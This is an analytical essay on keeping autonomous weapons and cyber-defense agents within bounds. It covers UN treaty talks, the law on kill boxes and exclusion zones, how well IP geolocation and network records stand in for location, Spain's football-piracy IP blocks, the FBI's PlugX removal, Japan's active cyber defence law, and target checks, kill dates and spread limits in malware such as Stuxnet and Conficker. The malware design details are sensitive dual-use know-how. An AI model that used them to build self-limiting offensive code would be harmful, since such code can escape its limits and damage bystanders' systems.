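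Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with heavy drone use, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a stronger mandate.

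In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, backed a call for negotiations.

Supporters of binding rules argue that the effects of these weapons are hard to predict and limit, and that it may be unclear who is responsible when one kills the wrong person. The UN human rights office has warned that weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals. National policy is easier to loosen than a treaty, as the 90-day deadline for rewriting the American directive illustrates.

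The United States has long argued in these talks that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that some autonomous functions can reduce harm to civilians. Russia also considers existing law sufficient. Campaigners accuse both countries of obstruction, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that leading developers of such weapons want fewer restrictions. Both accounts of their motives may be true. Diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) say some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

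InfoCom also reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions took that route and got strong treaties, but the United States and Russia joined neither. Even a treaty they joined would be hard to verify, because an inspector can count missiles but a crew can change the search area setting before each flight.

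### A zone does not turn the people in it into targets

All these proposals assume that a weapon inside its permitted area still has to find a lawful target. Armed forces have sometimes treated being inside the area as enough to justify an attack, which keeps $Z$ in the formula but drops $C$ and $I$.

A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, bans bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. If an enemy has three guns a kilometer apart in a town, an attacker may be able to strike each gun but may not shell the whole district. The United States and Israel haven't joined the protocol, but this ban is widely regarded as customary law, which binds them too. The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if the person's status is in doubt.

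A missile that finds and hits the three guns individually doesn't break the ban on treating separate objectives as one, even if its search area covers the whole town. Using it may still be unlawful if it can't tell a gun from a water tank, or if the attack would kill too many civilians relative to the military advantage. A commander would break the ban by programming a swarm of weapons to hit every building in the district because the guns were somewhere inside it.

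Land can sometimes be a military objective itself, as several countries, including the United Kingdom, stated when they joined the protocol. An army may therefore shell a mountain pass to stop the enemy from using it. A shepherd in the pass doesn't become a target, and the army has to count his likely death as civilian harm when it decides whether the attack is proportionate.

In the Vietnam War, American and South Vietnamese forces set up free-fire zones in areas they believed the enemy controlled. South Vietnamese officials approved the zones, and the forces often dropped leaflets or moved villagers to camps first. The zones were supposed to contain no friendly troops or civilians, so gunners could fire without seeing a target or requesting further approval. But many people stayed, or came back from the camps to their fields, and troops often treated anyone they found there as the enemy.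 Warnings can reduce the number of civilians in an area, but those who can't or won't leave are still civilians. Under current American doctrine, neither a free-fire area nor a kill box removes the need to identify a lawful target.

In both world wars, Germany declared large operational zones at sea and sank merchant ships in them without warning. The Nuremberg tribunal held that Admiral Karl Dönitz's order to sink neutral ships on sight in such zones violated a 1936 agreement on submarine warfare. The San Remo Manual, which a group of legal and naval experts completed in 1994, accepts exclusion zones as an exceptional measure. Under the manual, the same law applies inside a zone as outside, and a zone should be no larger and last no longer than military necessity requires. The state that declares the zone should also publish its limits and allow neutral ships safe passage.

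An enemy warship is a military objective wherever it is, so being outside an exclusion zone doesn't protect it from attack. In 1982, Britain declared an exclusion zone with a radius of 200 nautical miles around the Falkland Islands. A British submarine then sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano outside the zone, killing 323 people. The sinking remains controversial, but Britain had warned Argentina that it might attack threatening ships anywhere.

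In Gaza, the main dispute is about what troops did. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in March 2024 that commanders had treated areas around their positions as zones in which soldiers shot anyone who entered. In April 2025, Breaking the Silence, a group of Israeli veterans, published soldiers' accounts of a similar practice in the buffer zone inside Gaza's border. The Israeli military told the Associated Press, which had asked about soldiers' accounts of the buffer zone, that it doesn't seek to harm civilians and abides by international law.

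Two incidents in Gaza show why location is weak evidence of a threat. In December 2023, Israeli soldiers killed three escaped Israeli hostages who were carrying a white flag. The military said the shooting broke its rules of engagement. In October 2025, a week after a ceasefire began, Israeli fire killed 11 members of one family in a vehicle, according to Gaza's civil defense agency. The military said the vehicle had crossed the ceasefire line and kept approaching after warning shots, posing an imminent threat.

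The military did not claim in either case that being in the wrong place was enough to justify shooting. Its account of the second shooting depends on how the vehicle behaved after the warning shots. Ignoring warning shots can be much stronger evidence of hostile intent than crossing a line the driver can't see.

### How a boundary can help

The main reply to the legal objection is that a boundary can also protect civilians. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, such as checking that the target is military, estimating the likely civilian harm and warning people when circumstances permit. These precautions are easier to take in a small area over a short period. Military staff can study drone footage of every house in 2 km², but not in 500 km², and they can schedule a short attack for an hour when the market is closed.

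This reply is sound as long as the boundary, $x \in Z$, is added to the other conditions in the formula, since an extra condition can only reduce the number of things a weapon may attack. But if commanders drop the conditions on class and identification because they have a zone, everyone inside it becomes a possible target.

A missile like Brimstone has an additional on-board limit, since even inside its search area it must match a target's signature before it attacks. But the signature test is crude, so the crew must compensate by choosing the area carefully. A box drawn around a tank column in empty desert contains few things the missile could mistake for a tank. The same box over a town may contain ambulances, diggers and abandoned tanks with children on them, and nobody can call the missile back after launch.

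## What can stand in for place on a computer network

A search area on the ground works partly because a stretch of road has the same coordinates tomorrow as today, and no other road shares them. But people build computer networks and keep rearranging them. The U.S. Air Force's *Cyberspace Operations* distinguishes cyberspace from the "naturally-bounded domains" of air, land, sea and space. The owner of a cyber-defense agent has to define its zone $Z$ using some record about machines, and the boundary is only as accurate as that record.

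Six kinds of record could stand in for place on a computer network: a machine's physical location, its network address, the network segment it sits on, the account or cloud tenancy it belongs to, its entry in an asset inventory, and its legal owner.

### Location and address

The people who run a data center know which rack a server is in. Anyone else usually has to estimate a machine's location from its IP address, the number that network equipment uses to deliver traffic to it. Several companies publish databases that divide IP addresses into ranges and give each range one location, so every machine in a range appears to be in the same place.

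*Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these databases with 37,302 observations from 175 countries, collected from measurement devices with reported positions and from speed tests at schools. Depending on the database, the median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. The databases were off by more than 100 km for 9 to 20% of observations in Europe and 66 to 72% in Africa.

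The databases were much better at identifying countries. Each chose the wrong country less than 1% of the time, although the mistakes cluster. Two databases placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States. An agent told to act only on machines in Spain would therefore seldom be wrong about whether a machine was there, but one limited to Madrid often would be, especially with phones.

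A database from the company MaxMind gives each location an accuracy radius, but using it as a buffer, like the one around an engagement zone, would be unreliable. Nabi and colleagues found the true position outside the radius in 51% of cases, and in one case in ten the error was at least ten times the radius.

These figures also leave out most deliberate deception, because the researchers removed addresses that looked like VPNs (services that relay traffic to hide its origin). An attacker can rent a server in Frankfurt and control it from anywhere, so even a database that locates the server correctly doesn't show where the attacker is.

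An agent can skip the map and use the address itself as the boundary. A firewall compares each packet's address with a list, almost instantly and without error. The trouble is that addresses move between machines. In the school data, 4,872 schools appeared under 21,292 addresses in four weeks, or about 4.4 each. If each school used one address at a time and the changes came at random, a school changed address about every 8.3 days. The chance that an address recorded $\tau$ days ago still belongs to the same school is then

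$$P = e^{-\tau/8.3}$$

That is 89% after one day and 43% after a week. The estimate is rough, because schools with several lines would make it too pessimistic and changes between speed tests would make it too optimistic. But it suggests that a week-old list of home or school addresses may be wrong about as often as it is right.

Many devices can also share one address. A home router gives each device a private address but uses a single public address on the internet, and mobile carriers do the same for many subscribers. Blocking the address of one infected phone may therefore cut off other subscribers in another town. Different networks also reuse the same private addresses. A printer in one clinic may have the same private address as a heart monitor in another, so if the clinics merge their networks, an agent that isolates the printer by its address could cut off the monitor.

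### Segments, accounts and tenancies

A network segment is a part of a network that switches and firewalls keep separate from the rest, such as the part for a hospital's scanners. The same equipment records which port or wireless link each device uses, so an agent can check whether a device is in the segment at the moment it acts. A device's segment changes when someone moves a cable or an administrator edits a rule.

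Network segments can give a misleading picture of which machines affect each other. A remote worker's laptop may appear in the office segment while it shares a home network with an infected game console. Separation between segments is also rarely complete. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), everything short of physical isolation limits access but leaves the underlying connection in place. A hospital that isolates one segment may also disrupt machines elsewhere that rely on a server inside it.

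An account identifies a user or a program, whichever machine they are on. The agent checks the account against the organization's directory, which can be out of date, such as when someone leaves and nobody closes their account. Theft is the bigger problem, because a thief who has the password can make a valid login. Suspending the stolen account is within the agent's scope and usually makes sense, but the real user also loses access. If 30 programs share the account, all 30 stop working.

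A cloud tenancy is one customer's separate share of a cloud provider's machines. The agent needs credentials to act within the tenancy, and the provider's software blocks commands aimed at other customers' machines unless those customers have granted access. Tenancy is unusual among the six because an outside party enforces the boundary every time the agent acts.

Machines in the cloud may exist for only a few minutes. The provider's list of them stays current, but a saved copy does not. If a company gives up a server on Monday, the provider might assign its address to another customer on Tuesday. An attacker with stolen credentials can also start new machines inside the company's tenancy. The agent may shut those down because they run on the company's account, but being in the tenancy doesn't show that they are hostile.

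### Inventories and owners

An asset inventory is an organization's list of its own equipment. The agent can look up a device in it by serial number, hardware address or digital certificate. The certificate is the best of these because its secret key is hard to copy. Hardware addresses are easy to fake.

Each purchase, repair or disposal makes the inventory less accurate until someone updates it. The agent may treat an unlisted new ventilator as an intruder, or try to wipe a laptop that the company sold last month but never took off the list. But an inventory, unlike an address, can record what a machine does. An agent that knows a device is an infusion pump can apply a target class or a protected list.

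Geolocation has published error rates, but similar figures are hard to find for segments, tenancies and inventories, so the case for relying on these three rests mainly on how they work.

Legal ownership determines who can consent, but it is the slowest to check. It is recorded in contracts and company registers, and a merger or lease may change it while the machine keeps running as before. A rented server can involve a hosting company that owns the hardware, a shop that rents part of it and an attacker who has broken into the shop's software. The registry entry for the server's address would probably name only the hosting company. Similar cases occur inside an organization, such as a hospital scanner that the manufacturer still owns and maintains remotely.

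### Layers and colors of cyberspace

The American military describes networks in three layers. The physical layer is the equipment and its connections. The logical layer includes things that depend on software and addressing, such as a website that runs on servers in several countries. The persona layer is made up of accounts and other digital identities. One person may have many accounts, and a group of hackers may share one.

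Physical location belongs to the physical layer, addresses and segments mostly to the logical layer, and accounts to the persona layer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff start from the physical layer to work out which country's law applies. But planners may know the logical location of a virtual machine without knowing where the computer that runs it is, so they can identify a target exactly and still not know which country's law applies to it.

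The manual also sorts networks by color, according to who protects or controls them:

- Blue networks are those that the United States and its partners protect, plus others the Department of Defense may be ordered to protect.
- Red networks are those that an adversary owns or controls.
- Gray networks are all the rest.

An adversary "controls" a machine here only if it can direct the machine's operations to the exclusion of others. A hidden presence isn't enough. A server that a foreign hospital still uses for patient records is therefore gray, even if attackers secretly relay commands through it. Destroying the server might stop the attack, but the hospital would lose its records.

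A blue network can still contain enemies. According to the manual, American forces and an adversary can occupy the same part of a network without knowing of each other. Orders keep friendly troops out of an open kill box, but they can't clear ordinary users out of a network that those users need for their work.

The Department of Defense's standing order to protect its own network gives defenders advance authority to isolate machines, reroute traffic and restore systems within that network. They need a separate mission order for what the manual calls response actions, which are defensive actions taken outside the defended network without the permission of the affected system's owner. That order requires careful attention to scope, rules of engagement and measurable objectives.

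Ownership explains much of the difference. An organization that lets an agent shut down its own payroll server accepts the loss and can restart the server, but if the agent shuts down somebody else's server, the loss falls on someone who never agreed to it. The defender also knows less about a foreign machine, including who is really using it, and the country where the machine is located may object. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that some response actions could amount to a use of force.

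Authority also has limits inside the military's network. A command can generally defend the segment it owns, but not in ways that would compromise systems outside its responsibility. A central headquarters coordinates actions that affect more than one command.

### Spain's football blocks

Spain has in effect run a large test of using network addresses as a boundary. In December 2024 a commercial court in Barcelona ordered internet providers to block addresses linked to pirated broadcasts of matches in LALIGA, Spain's top football league. The blocks began in February 2025. They have a defined zone (listed addresses), a time limit (the match) and a purpose (stopping pirated streams), and the court approved them in advance.

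The best measurements are in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, by the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit that gathers connection tests from volunteers. OONI compared tests from Spanish networks between January and June 2026 with tests from Frankfurt, hour by hour. It defined a blocked address as one that worked from Frankfurt but failed almost every time from Spain. It also counted cases where a provider intercepted the connection with a false security certificate. OONI then checked which of 9.2 million popular domains used the blocked addresses.

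It found 554,507 affected domains, roughly 6% of those tested. They included national chapters of Amnesty International, the Australian Senate and an Amazon storage service that other software depends on. In many of the match hours it studied, blocking 4 to 20 addresses was enough to affect more than 400,000 domains.

The damage depended on how each hosting company uses its addresses:

| Company | Blocked addresses | Affected domains | Domains per blocked address |
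|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (main network) | 4,286 | 11,647 | 3 |
| Cloudflare (main network) | 2,218 | 501,305 | 226 |
| Squarespace | 1 | 18,592 | 18,592 |

Cloudflare relays traffic for a vast number of websites and puts many of them behind the same few addresses. Its average of 226 domains per address understates the worst cases, since 20 addresses that affect 400,000 domains must affect an average of at least 20,000 each.

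The 554,507 domains include the pirate sites that the blocks were meant to stop, so The Next Web (2026) goes slightly too far in calling the blocked sites it counts legitimate. The total also doesn't show how many people were affected, and few people in Spain may have wanted the Australian Senate's website during a match. OONI had no domain scans of its own from before May 2026, so it used the earliest later scan for that period. But its volunteers tested only some addresses, so it probably missed many blocks. Cloudflare, the league's main opponent in this dispute, sponsored part of the work, according to Coinerella's blog post *First, You Got To Get Mad*. OONI says it reached its findings independently, and its tests are public, so anyone can check them.

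Xataka On's *Spanish soccer league ordered ISPs to block access to Cloudflare* quotes a user who said the blocks kept a student from opening digital schoolbooks for three weekends in a row.

In *The Committee on Economic Affairs, Trade and Digital Transformation* (October 2025), LALIGA defends the blocks as "proportional, targeted, and time-limited" and says that staff verify and document each illegal broadcast before blocking. It accuses Cloudflare of ignoring notices and deliberately placing legitimate sites on the same addresses as pirates. The league doesn't appear to have answered the OONI figures, which came out after the statement.

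OONI's findings support the claim about time, since most providers started blocking shortly before kickoff and stopped soon after the final whistle. The blocking is "targeted" by address but not by website, so it also affects unrelated sites. The league may be right that Cloudflare could do more to remove pirates, but that doesn't help the owner of an unrelated shop. Insider Sport's *La Liga's anti-piracy collateral damage* (2026) reports that when Carles Enric, who owns an affected site, complained to the league, it told him to contact Cloudflare. Vodafone, an internet provider, told him there was no guaranteed way to prevent such damage.

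A protected list could have prevented much of it. OONI cites a 2023 paper from the European Union's intellectual property office that recommends excluding address ranges known to host many customers. This would greatly weaken the league's blocking, because pirates would have a reason to move to the excluded addresses and many already use a shared host. The league says that 38% of its piracy passed through Cloudflare as of May 2025.

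Italy has had a similar experience with its blocking system, Piracy Shield. *An Italian case study* (2025), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, counts 6,712 domains that the system had fully blocked by accident in June 2025. Blocks on IP addresses used for web hosting alone accounted for 6,027 of them, or 90%, while blocks on domain names did far less damage.

Blocking addresses may be reasonable against ordinary attackers. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that almost half the addresses on several security blocklists hosted only one domain, so blocking one of those would not cut off other domains. But the typical address is a poor guide to the total harm. If an agent blocks 100 addresses, of which 50 host one site each, 49 host ten each and one hosts 18,592, the last address accounts for 97% of the affected sites. An agent would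 need to estimate how many sites share an address before blocking it.

The Spanish providers changed settings only on their own equipment, but the effects still reached websites in Australia. A company that blocks the same address at its own firewall does less harm because only its own staff lose access, but those staff may need a supplier's website at that address.

### Deleting malware inside one country

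American investigators have used a national border as the limit on a cyber operation. PlugX is malware that lets hackers control Windows computers remotely. A group that the US government links to China used a version that always contacted a server at the same address. French police gained access to that server and could then send commands to every infected computer that contacted it.

The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, written in December 2024 for the ninth in a series of warrants, describes how the removal worked. When an infected computer contacted the server, the server requested the computer's IP address. If the computer was in the United States, the server sent a command already built into the malware, which made PlugX stop running and delete its own files. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files. The warrant allowed this for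 14 days and did not let the FBI copy the owners' files.

The operation ended when the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department announced that month that it had removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks.

Of the limits in a bounded grant, the one on target class was the strongest in this case. Only a computer running that version of PlugX could carry out the command, so an uninfected computer was safe from it even if the FBI had the computer's location wrong.

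The national border was a less precise limit. The FBI asserts that the command would affect only US computers, but it also states in the same affidavit that an address reveals location only "within limits". Even a small error rate matters when most infected computers are abroad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4,000 are in the United States and 96,000 elsewhere, and that 0.5% of the foreign ones appear to be American. The command would then reach 480 foreign computers, about 11% of all recipients. This mistake would do little harm if the command only deleted malware, but it would be serious if the command disabled the computers.

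The number of addresses was also a poor measure of the number of machines. At least 45,000 US addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, more than ten times the number of computers and networks cleaned. Changing addresses probably explain part of the gap, though some infected computers may have disappeared or never contacted the server while a warrant was in force.

The FBI could act without knowing who owned each computer. It asked internet providers to pass a notice to the affected customers, because the providers could match an address to a name. It already had a magistrate judge's authorization in place of the owners' consent. Under a federal rule on remote searches, one judge can authorize a search of damaged computers in five or more court districts, so investigators didn't need a warrant from each district.

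### Japan's law on hostile servers

Japan has gone further and allowed its officials to act on servers in other countries. On 16 May 2025, parliament approved two acts that lawyers call the Active Cyber Defence Acts (Onodera, Tanaka and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Police will handle most attacks and the armed forces will handle the more complex ones (Cybersecurity Help, *Japan passes cybersecurity law granting powers for preemptive defense*). Either may neutralize an attacker's server, for example by deleting harmful programs from it.

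Because the server can be abroad, Japan's law limits the power by purpose and approval rather than by border. Officials may act on signs of a serious attack, and an independent panel must approve in advance any neutralizing of hostile servers or collection of communications data, according to Security Affairs' *Japan passed a law allowing preemptive offensive cyber actions*. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* says the panel must "approve or review" actions, which suggests that some checks may come afterward.

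Prior approval resembles centralized control in air defense, where a headquarters must permit each shot. It provides an outside check, but attackers can abandon a rented server within hours, and the hosting company may give the server's address to someone else. Officers would therefore have to confirm that the server was still hostile just before acting. The panel's approval also authorizes the operation only under Japanese law, and the country where the server is located may still regard the operation as an intrusion.

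Japan's monitoring rules depend on borders. Digital Watch's *Japan approves preemptive cyberdefence law* reports that the government may monitor addresses in traffic that crosses Japan's borders but not domestic messages. Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026) describes concerns that communications within Japan will be monitored too. This distinction would be hard to apply in software in some cases, since a message between two people in Osaka may pass through a server abroad.

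The government is introducing the powers in stages. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law* forecast that remote access and neutralization would begin within a year and a half of the law, and the use of communications data within two and a half years. In March 2026 the cabinet set 1 October as the start date for operations by the police and armed forces. That date has passed, but the government doesn't appear to have publicly described any operation.

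### Inside the network and beyond it

| Substitute for place | On the defender's own network | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical location | Firm for fixed equipment, weaker for laptops and phones | Good enough for most countries, poor for cities, easy for an attacker to exploit |
| Network address | Firm if the agent reads current assignments | Exact, but other people may share it or have taken it over |
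| Network segment | Firm while the rules and connections are as recorded | Usually invisible to outsiders |
| Account or cloud tenancy | Firm as a limit on what the agent can reach, weak as proof of who is using it | Only the provider can reliably match it to a customer |
| Inventory entry | As good as its upkeep | No list the defender can rely on |
| Legal owner | Mostly known, apart from leased and personal equipment | Slow to establish, often only with a provider's help |

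A defender has an advantage on its own network because it controls both the record of what is on it and the equipment itself. A hospital can walk to a machine, read its label and correct the inventory, and it can set its switches and cloud accounts to reject any command outside the agent's scope. Outside its network, it has to rely on other people's records and usually learns of a mistake only when someone complains.

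It can also require several records to agree. If 2% of inventory entries are wrong, 1% of machines are on a different segment from the one the agent expects, and these errors are independent, both checks fail on only one machine in 5,000. But the errors may not be independent. If a technician mislabels a ventilator as an office computer, and software uses that label to fill in both the inventory and the segment map, both checks will misidentify the ventilator in the same way.

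## Expiry dates, target checks and protected lists in software

Programmers can also build limits into software, so that a program checks the date, the machine it is running on or a list of exceptions before it acts. Much of the public evidence on such limits comes from malware. Malware writers often added them for selfish reasons, such as avoiding detection, but researchers have taken the code apart and reported which limits worked.

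### Eighteen pieces of malware

*A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage* (Raymond, Conti and two colleagues, 2013) is about how a military could keep a cyber weapon from harming bystanders. The four researchers, who worked at the US Military Academy, US Cyber Command and a security company, surveyed 18 pieces of malware, from Elk Cloner in 1982 to Flame in 2012.

One simple limit is a check for an earlier infection. The Stoned virus of 1987 spread on floppy disks by replacing the boot sector, which holds the code that starts the computer, and moving the original elsewhere on the disk. A second infection would have overwritten the saved original, so the virus skipped disks it had already infected.

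Other authors used dates as limits. Michelangelo deleted data only on 6 March, Code Red II stopped on 1 October 2001, and MyDoom stopped spreading on 12 February 2004. Welchia, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), had an end date of 1 January 2004. It is the closest of the 18 to a cyber-defense agent, because it broke into computers to remove another worm, Blaster, and fix the flaw that had let Blaster in. But its search for machines to repair created so much traffic that it slowed some networks badly, and neither its end date nor its helpful purpose limited that traffic.

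Some malware limits how far each copy can spread. Melissa, in 1999, e-mailed itself to no more than 50 entries in a victim's address book. If each infected machine makes at most $k$ attempts and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, one machine infects on average

$$R = kp$$

others, and the $n$th round of spreading adds about $R^n$ machines. With $k = 50$, the outbreak grows whenever more than 2% of the e-mails cause a new infection. At 10%, $R$ is 5 and the fifth round alone adds 3,125 machines. A limit on each copy is therefore a weak limit on the total.

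### Who applies the limit

Raymond and colleagues divide these limits, which they call controls, by who or what makes the decision. Under passive control, the program observes its surroundings and decides by its own logic. Under active control, someone outside sends it commands or new code. For example, Flame's operators could send a command that wiped it from an infected machine. A hybrid control combines the two, as when a program checks a machine's configuration before deciding whether to contact its operators.

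A passive limit still works when the link is down, but it can't handle situations the programmer didn't foresee. An active limit can handle them only while the link works. An air defense battery faces the same choice between relying on the orders it has already loaded and relying on a headquarters it may not be able to reach.

The study also sorts controls into five planes of cyberspace, extending a scheme that two of its authors, Fanelli and Conti, published in 2012.

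| Plane | What it covers | Example of a limit | Who or what usually applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic | Where the machine is | Someone has to bring the program to the site | A person |
| Physical | Hardware and attached devices | Act only if a certain device is attached | The program |
| Logical | Operating system, applications, addresses and settings | Act only on one version of an operating system | The program |
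| Persona | Accounts and other digital identities | Act only where a certain account is in use | The program or its controller |
| Supervisory | The people and systems in command | Stop when ordered to | A person or a command system |

The study lists 23 mechanisms across the planes, 15 of which are passive. The labels aren't fully consistent. The study calls a counter that limits automatic copying "active", although the program can apply it without outside help.

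The survey is good evidence that programmers can write many kinds of limit, but weaker evidence that the limits work. It uses examples selected to be representative, and its table mostly records which checks were in the code. Its framework also counts being identified as the attacker as an unwanted effect, along with hitting the wrong machine. Hiding the attacker's identity protects only the attacker and makes it harder for victims to hold anyone responsible when a limit fails.

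### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is a worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The centrifuges weren't connected to the internet, so the worm had to operate largely on its own after its release, as Bellovin, Landau and Lin explain in *Limiting the undesired impact of cyber weapons* (2017). Raymond and colleagues call it one of the most tightly controlled pieces of malware ever discovered, but they also say that two of its limits didn't work.

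| Limit | Intended effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop date | No new installations after 24 June 2012 | Still about two years away when researchers discovered the worm |
| Drive limit | Delete itself from a USB drive after three infections | Did not work |
| Age limit | Delete itself after 21 days | Did not work |
| Target check | Interfere only with certain Siemens controllers that ran large groups of frequency converters from two manufacturers | Worked |

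The controllers directed frequency converters, which set the speed of motors. The target check required at least 33 converters, and few factories would have that many.

Stuxnet left Natanz on USB drives and on infected computers that people connected to other networks. Bellovin and colleagues list Indonesia, India and the United States among the countries where it turned up, but say it destroyed equipment only at Natanz. Elsewhere it found no matching equipment and stayed inert, although the owners still had to pay to remove it.

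Even a working drive limit might not have contained the worm. If every infected machine passed it to one new drive, and every drive infected three new machines, the tenth round would add 59,049 machines. The stop date would eventually have ended new infections on machines whose clocks were correct. But the worm checked the date before installing itself, so this check alone wouldn't have removed existing copies.

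The target check had an advantage over the limits on spreading, because the worm did nothing to a controller unless it found a match. The worm's makers also knew the plant's equipment in unusual detail, and they had a selfish reason to get the check right, since damage in other factories would have led people to investigate.

This success is only modest evidence that target checks work in general. Natanz had a rare combination of equipment, so there were few places where the check could have gone wrong. Recognizing one particular office computer among millions of similar ones would be much harder.

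### The Morris worm and Conficker

Robert Tappan Morris released his worm in November 1988. It could infect only two families of computers running versions of the Unix operating system, and it checked whether a machine already had a copy. But Morris worried that defenders would use this check to keep the worm out, so he made the worm skip it one time in seven.

Suppose every machine on a network has a copy of the worm, and each copy tries to infect another machine seven times an hour. One of those attempts skips the check for an existing copy and succeeds, so the number of copies roughly doubles every hour. After ten hours there would be about 1,000 copies per machine. These numbers are invented, but Morris's real worm also multiplied much faster than he expected, and it degraded much of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Raymond and colleagues blame his poor understanding of how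 fast it would spread and his incomplete testing.

A target check like Stuxnet's would not have prevented the harm done by the Morris worm, which overloaded machines by running too many copies of itself rather than by attacking them.

The first version of Conficker, a worm that researchers identified in November 2008, did not infect computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout or a Ukrainian network address. Raymond and colleagues don't explain the purpose, but the worm's author may have wanted to avoid trouble with the local police. The keyboard layout was only a rough indicator of location. The worm would skip a computer in Toronto that had a Ukrainian layout, but it could infect one in Kyiv that had only an English layout unless the network address was Ukrainian.

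Using two signs made the exclusion more reliable, because either one was enough to exempt a computer. Suppose 30% of computers in Ukraine have no Ukrainian keyboard layout, 5% have addresses that appear foreign, and the two are independent. Only 1.5% would then be left exposed. A target check should instead require every sign to match, so that one coincidental match can't make a bystander a target.

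Stuxnet's target check and Conficker's exclusion also treat unknown machines differently. In the formula for a bounded grant, Stuxnet did damage only if $x \in C$, so it spared anything it couldn't classify. Conficker required only $x \notin N$, so it infected any vulnerable machine that showed neither sign, much as a weapons free zone works in air defense. An exclusion is safe only if its list is nearly complete, and the malware's author can remove the exclusion in the next version.

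### Can anyone predict what released code will do?

According to Raymond and colleagues, Fanelli and Conti argued in 2012 that attackers can affect chosen systems while keeping the effects on others small. Raymond and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Bellovin and colleagues require that an attacker be able to direct the weapon at designated targets and that the weapon do as little significant harm as possible to anything else. They say that attacks on Estonia, Georgia, Iran and Sony caused no significant damage beyond the original targets.

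Most of these cases don't test limits in software. In Estonia and Georgia, attackers flooded websites with traffic, which can't copy itself to new victims. At Sony, people spent months exploring the network and chose which systems to break into. Of the four attacks, only Stuxnet had to recognize its target largely by itself. Bellovin and colleagues also allow a target to be as large as a nation. The attacks on Georgia disrupted news and financial websites as well as government ones, so an attack can stay within a target that large and still fall mostly on civilians.

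Shamoon, which erased disks at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, spread through shared network drives, and this kept it inside the company. A limit of this kind works even if the program can't identify anything, because the program has no way to leave the network. But it can still spread as far as the network reaches. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware entered Ukrainian companies mainly through an update to tax software, then spread through the corporate networks of multinationals, such as the shipping company Maersk, to their offices in other countries.

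Cobb and Lee argue in *Malware is Called Malicious for a Reason* (2014) that nobody can accurately predict the effects of released code. Both worked for ESET, which sells antivirus software. They consider a virus that would analyze attacks on a country, identify the machines they came from and disable those machines, and they assess it against 12 objections to "good" viruses that the researcher Vesselin Bontchev compiled in 1994. They see problems in all 12 areas, including loss of control, harm to systems the virus passes through and the difficulty of fixing a bug after release.

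Cobb and Lee also ask what happens if the target's software or hardware changes just before or after the attack. Commercial software companies test their products at length and still keep engineers ready on launch day, because some problems always get through. In support, they cite Raymond and colleagues, who accept that control is only as good as the intelligence behind it.

Some of their questions set too high a standard. They ask whether an attacker can "guarantee" that nobody will copy any part of the code or its design, which no military could promise for most weapons. A change of equipment also matters less when the target check is narrow. If Natanz had replaced its controllers, Stuxnet would probably have failed to find a match and done nothing.

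The harder problem is a change in who depends on the target. Bellovin and colleagues give the example of a foreign ministry's mail server that the health ministry also uses. The server would pass any check of its make, address and owner, but disabling it would cut off the health ministry's mail too. The sharing may have begun only recently, and an attacker may not find out about it beforehand.

Partial damage can also be worse than destruction. Programmers often plan for lost connections, so other machines may cope if a server disappears. But if the server starts sending wrong or late data, those machines may keep using it without noticing the fault.

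Both sides expect other people to reuse the code. Unlike a spent missile, malware arrives in working order, and whoever recovers it can remove the stop date and the target check. Cobb and Lee report that criminals soon copied Stuxnet's use of stolen certificates to make malware look legitimate. Bellovin and colleagues suggest that attackers could later disclose the flaws they used so that potential victims can fix them. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, fears of unintended consequences may be exaggerated and the effects temporary, but widespread and lasting damage is also possible.

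On the evidence so far, a narrow target check can limit direct damage well, but limits on spreading are much less dependable. A cyber-defense agent on its owner's network does not need to copy itself, so it can avoid the problem of spreading, though it still faces the problem of the shared mail server.

### A red cross for servers

On the ground, symbols can supplement a protected list. A gunner who sees a red cross on a roof knows that the building is marked as protected, even if it isn't on the map. A hospital's server has no such mark. According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the organization has been working on one since 2020 and, after nearly four years of consultations, chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem.

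The emblem is a cryptographic signature that software can check automatically. It would cover the systems of the Red Cross and Red Crescent and of military and civilian health services. *Red Cross plans digital emblem to protect humanitarian services from cyberattacks* (Taştan Sevinç, 2026) reports that the ICRC and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, presented a prototype on 9 July 2026, and that several national Red Cross societies have tested it. The ICRC has its own reasons to want such protection, since attackers in 2022 reached servers that held its data on more than 515,000 people.

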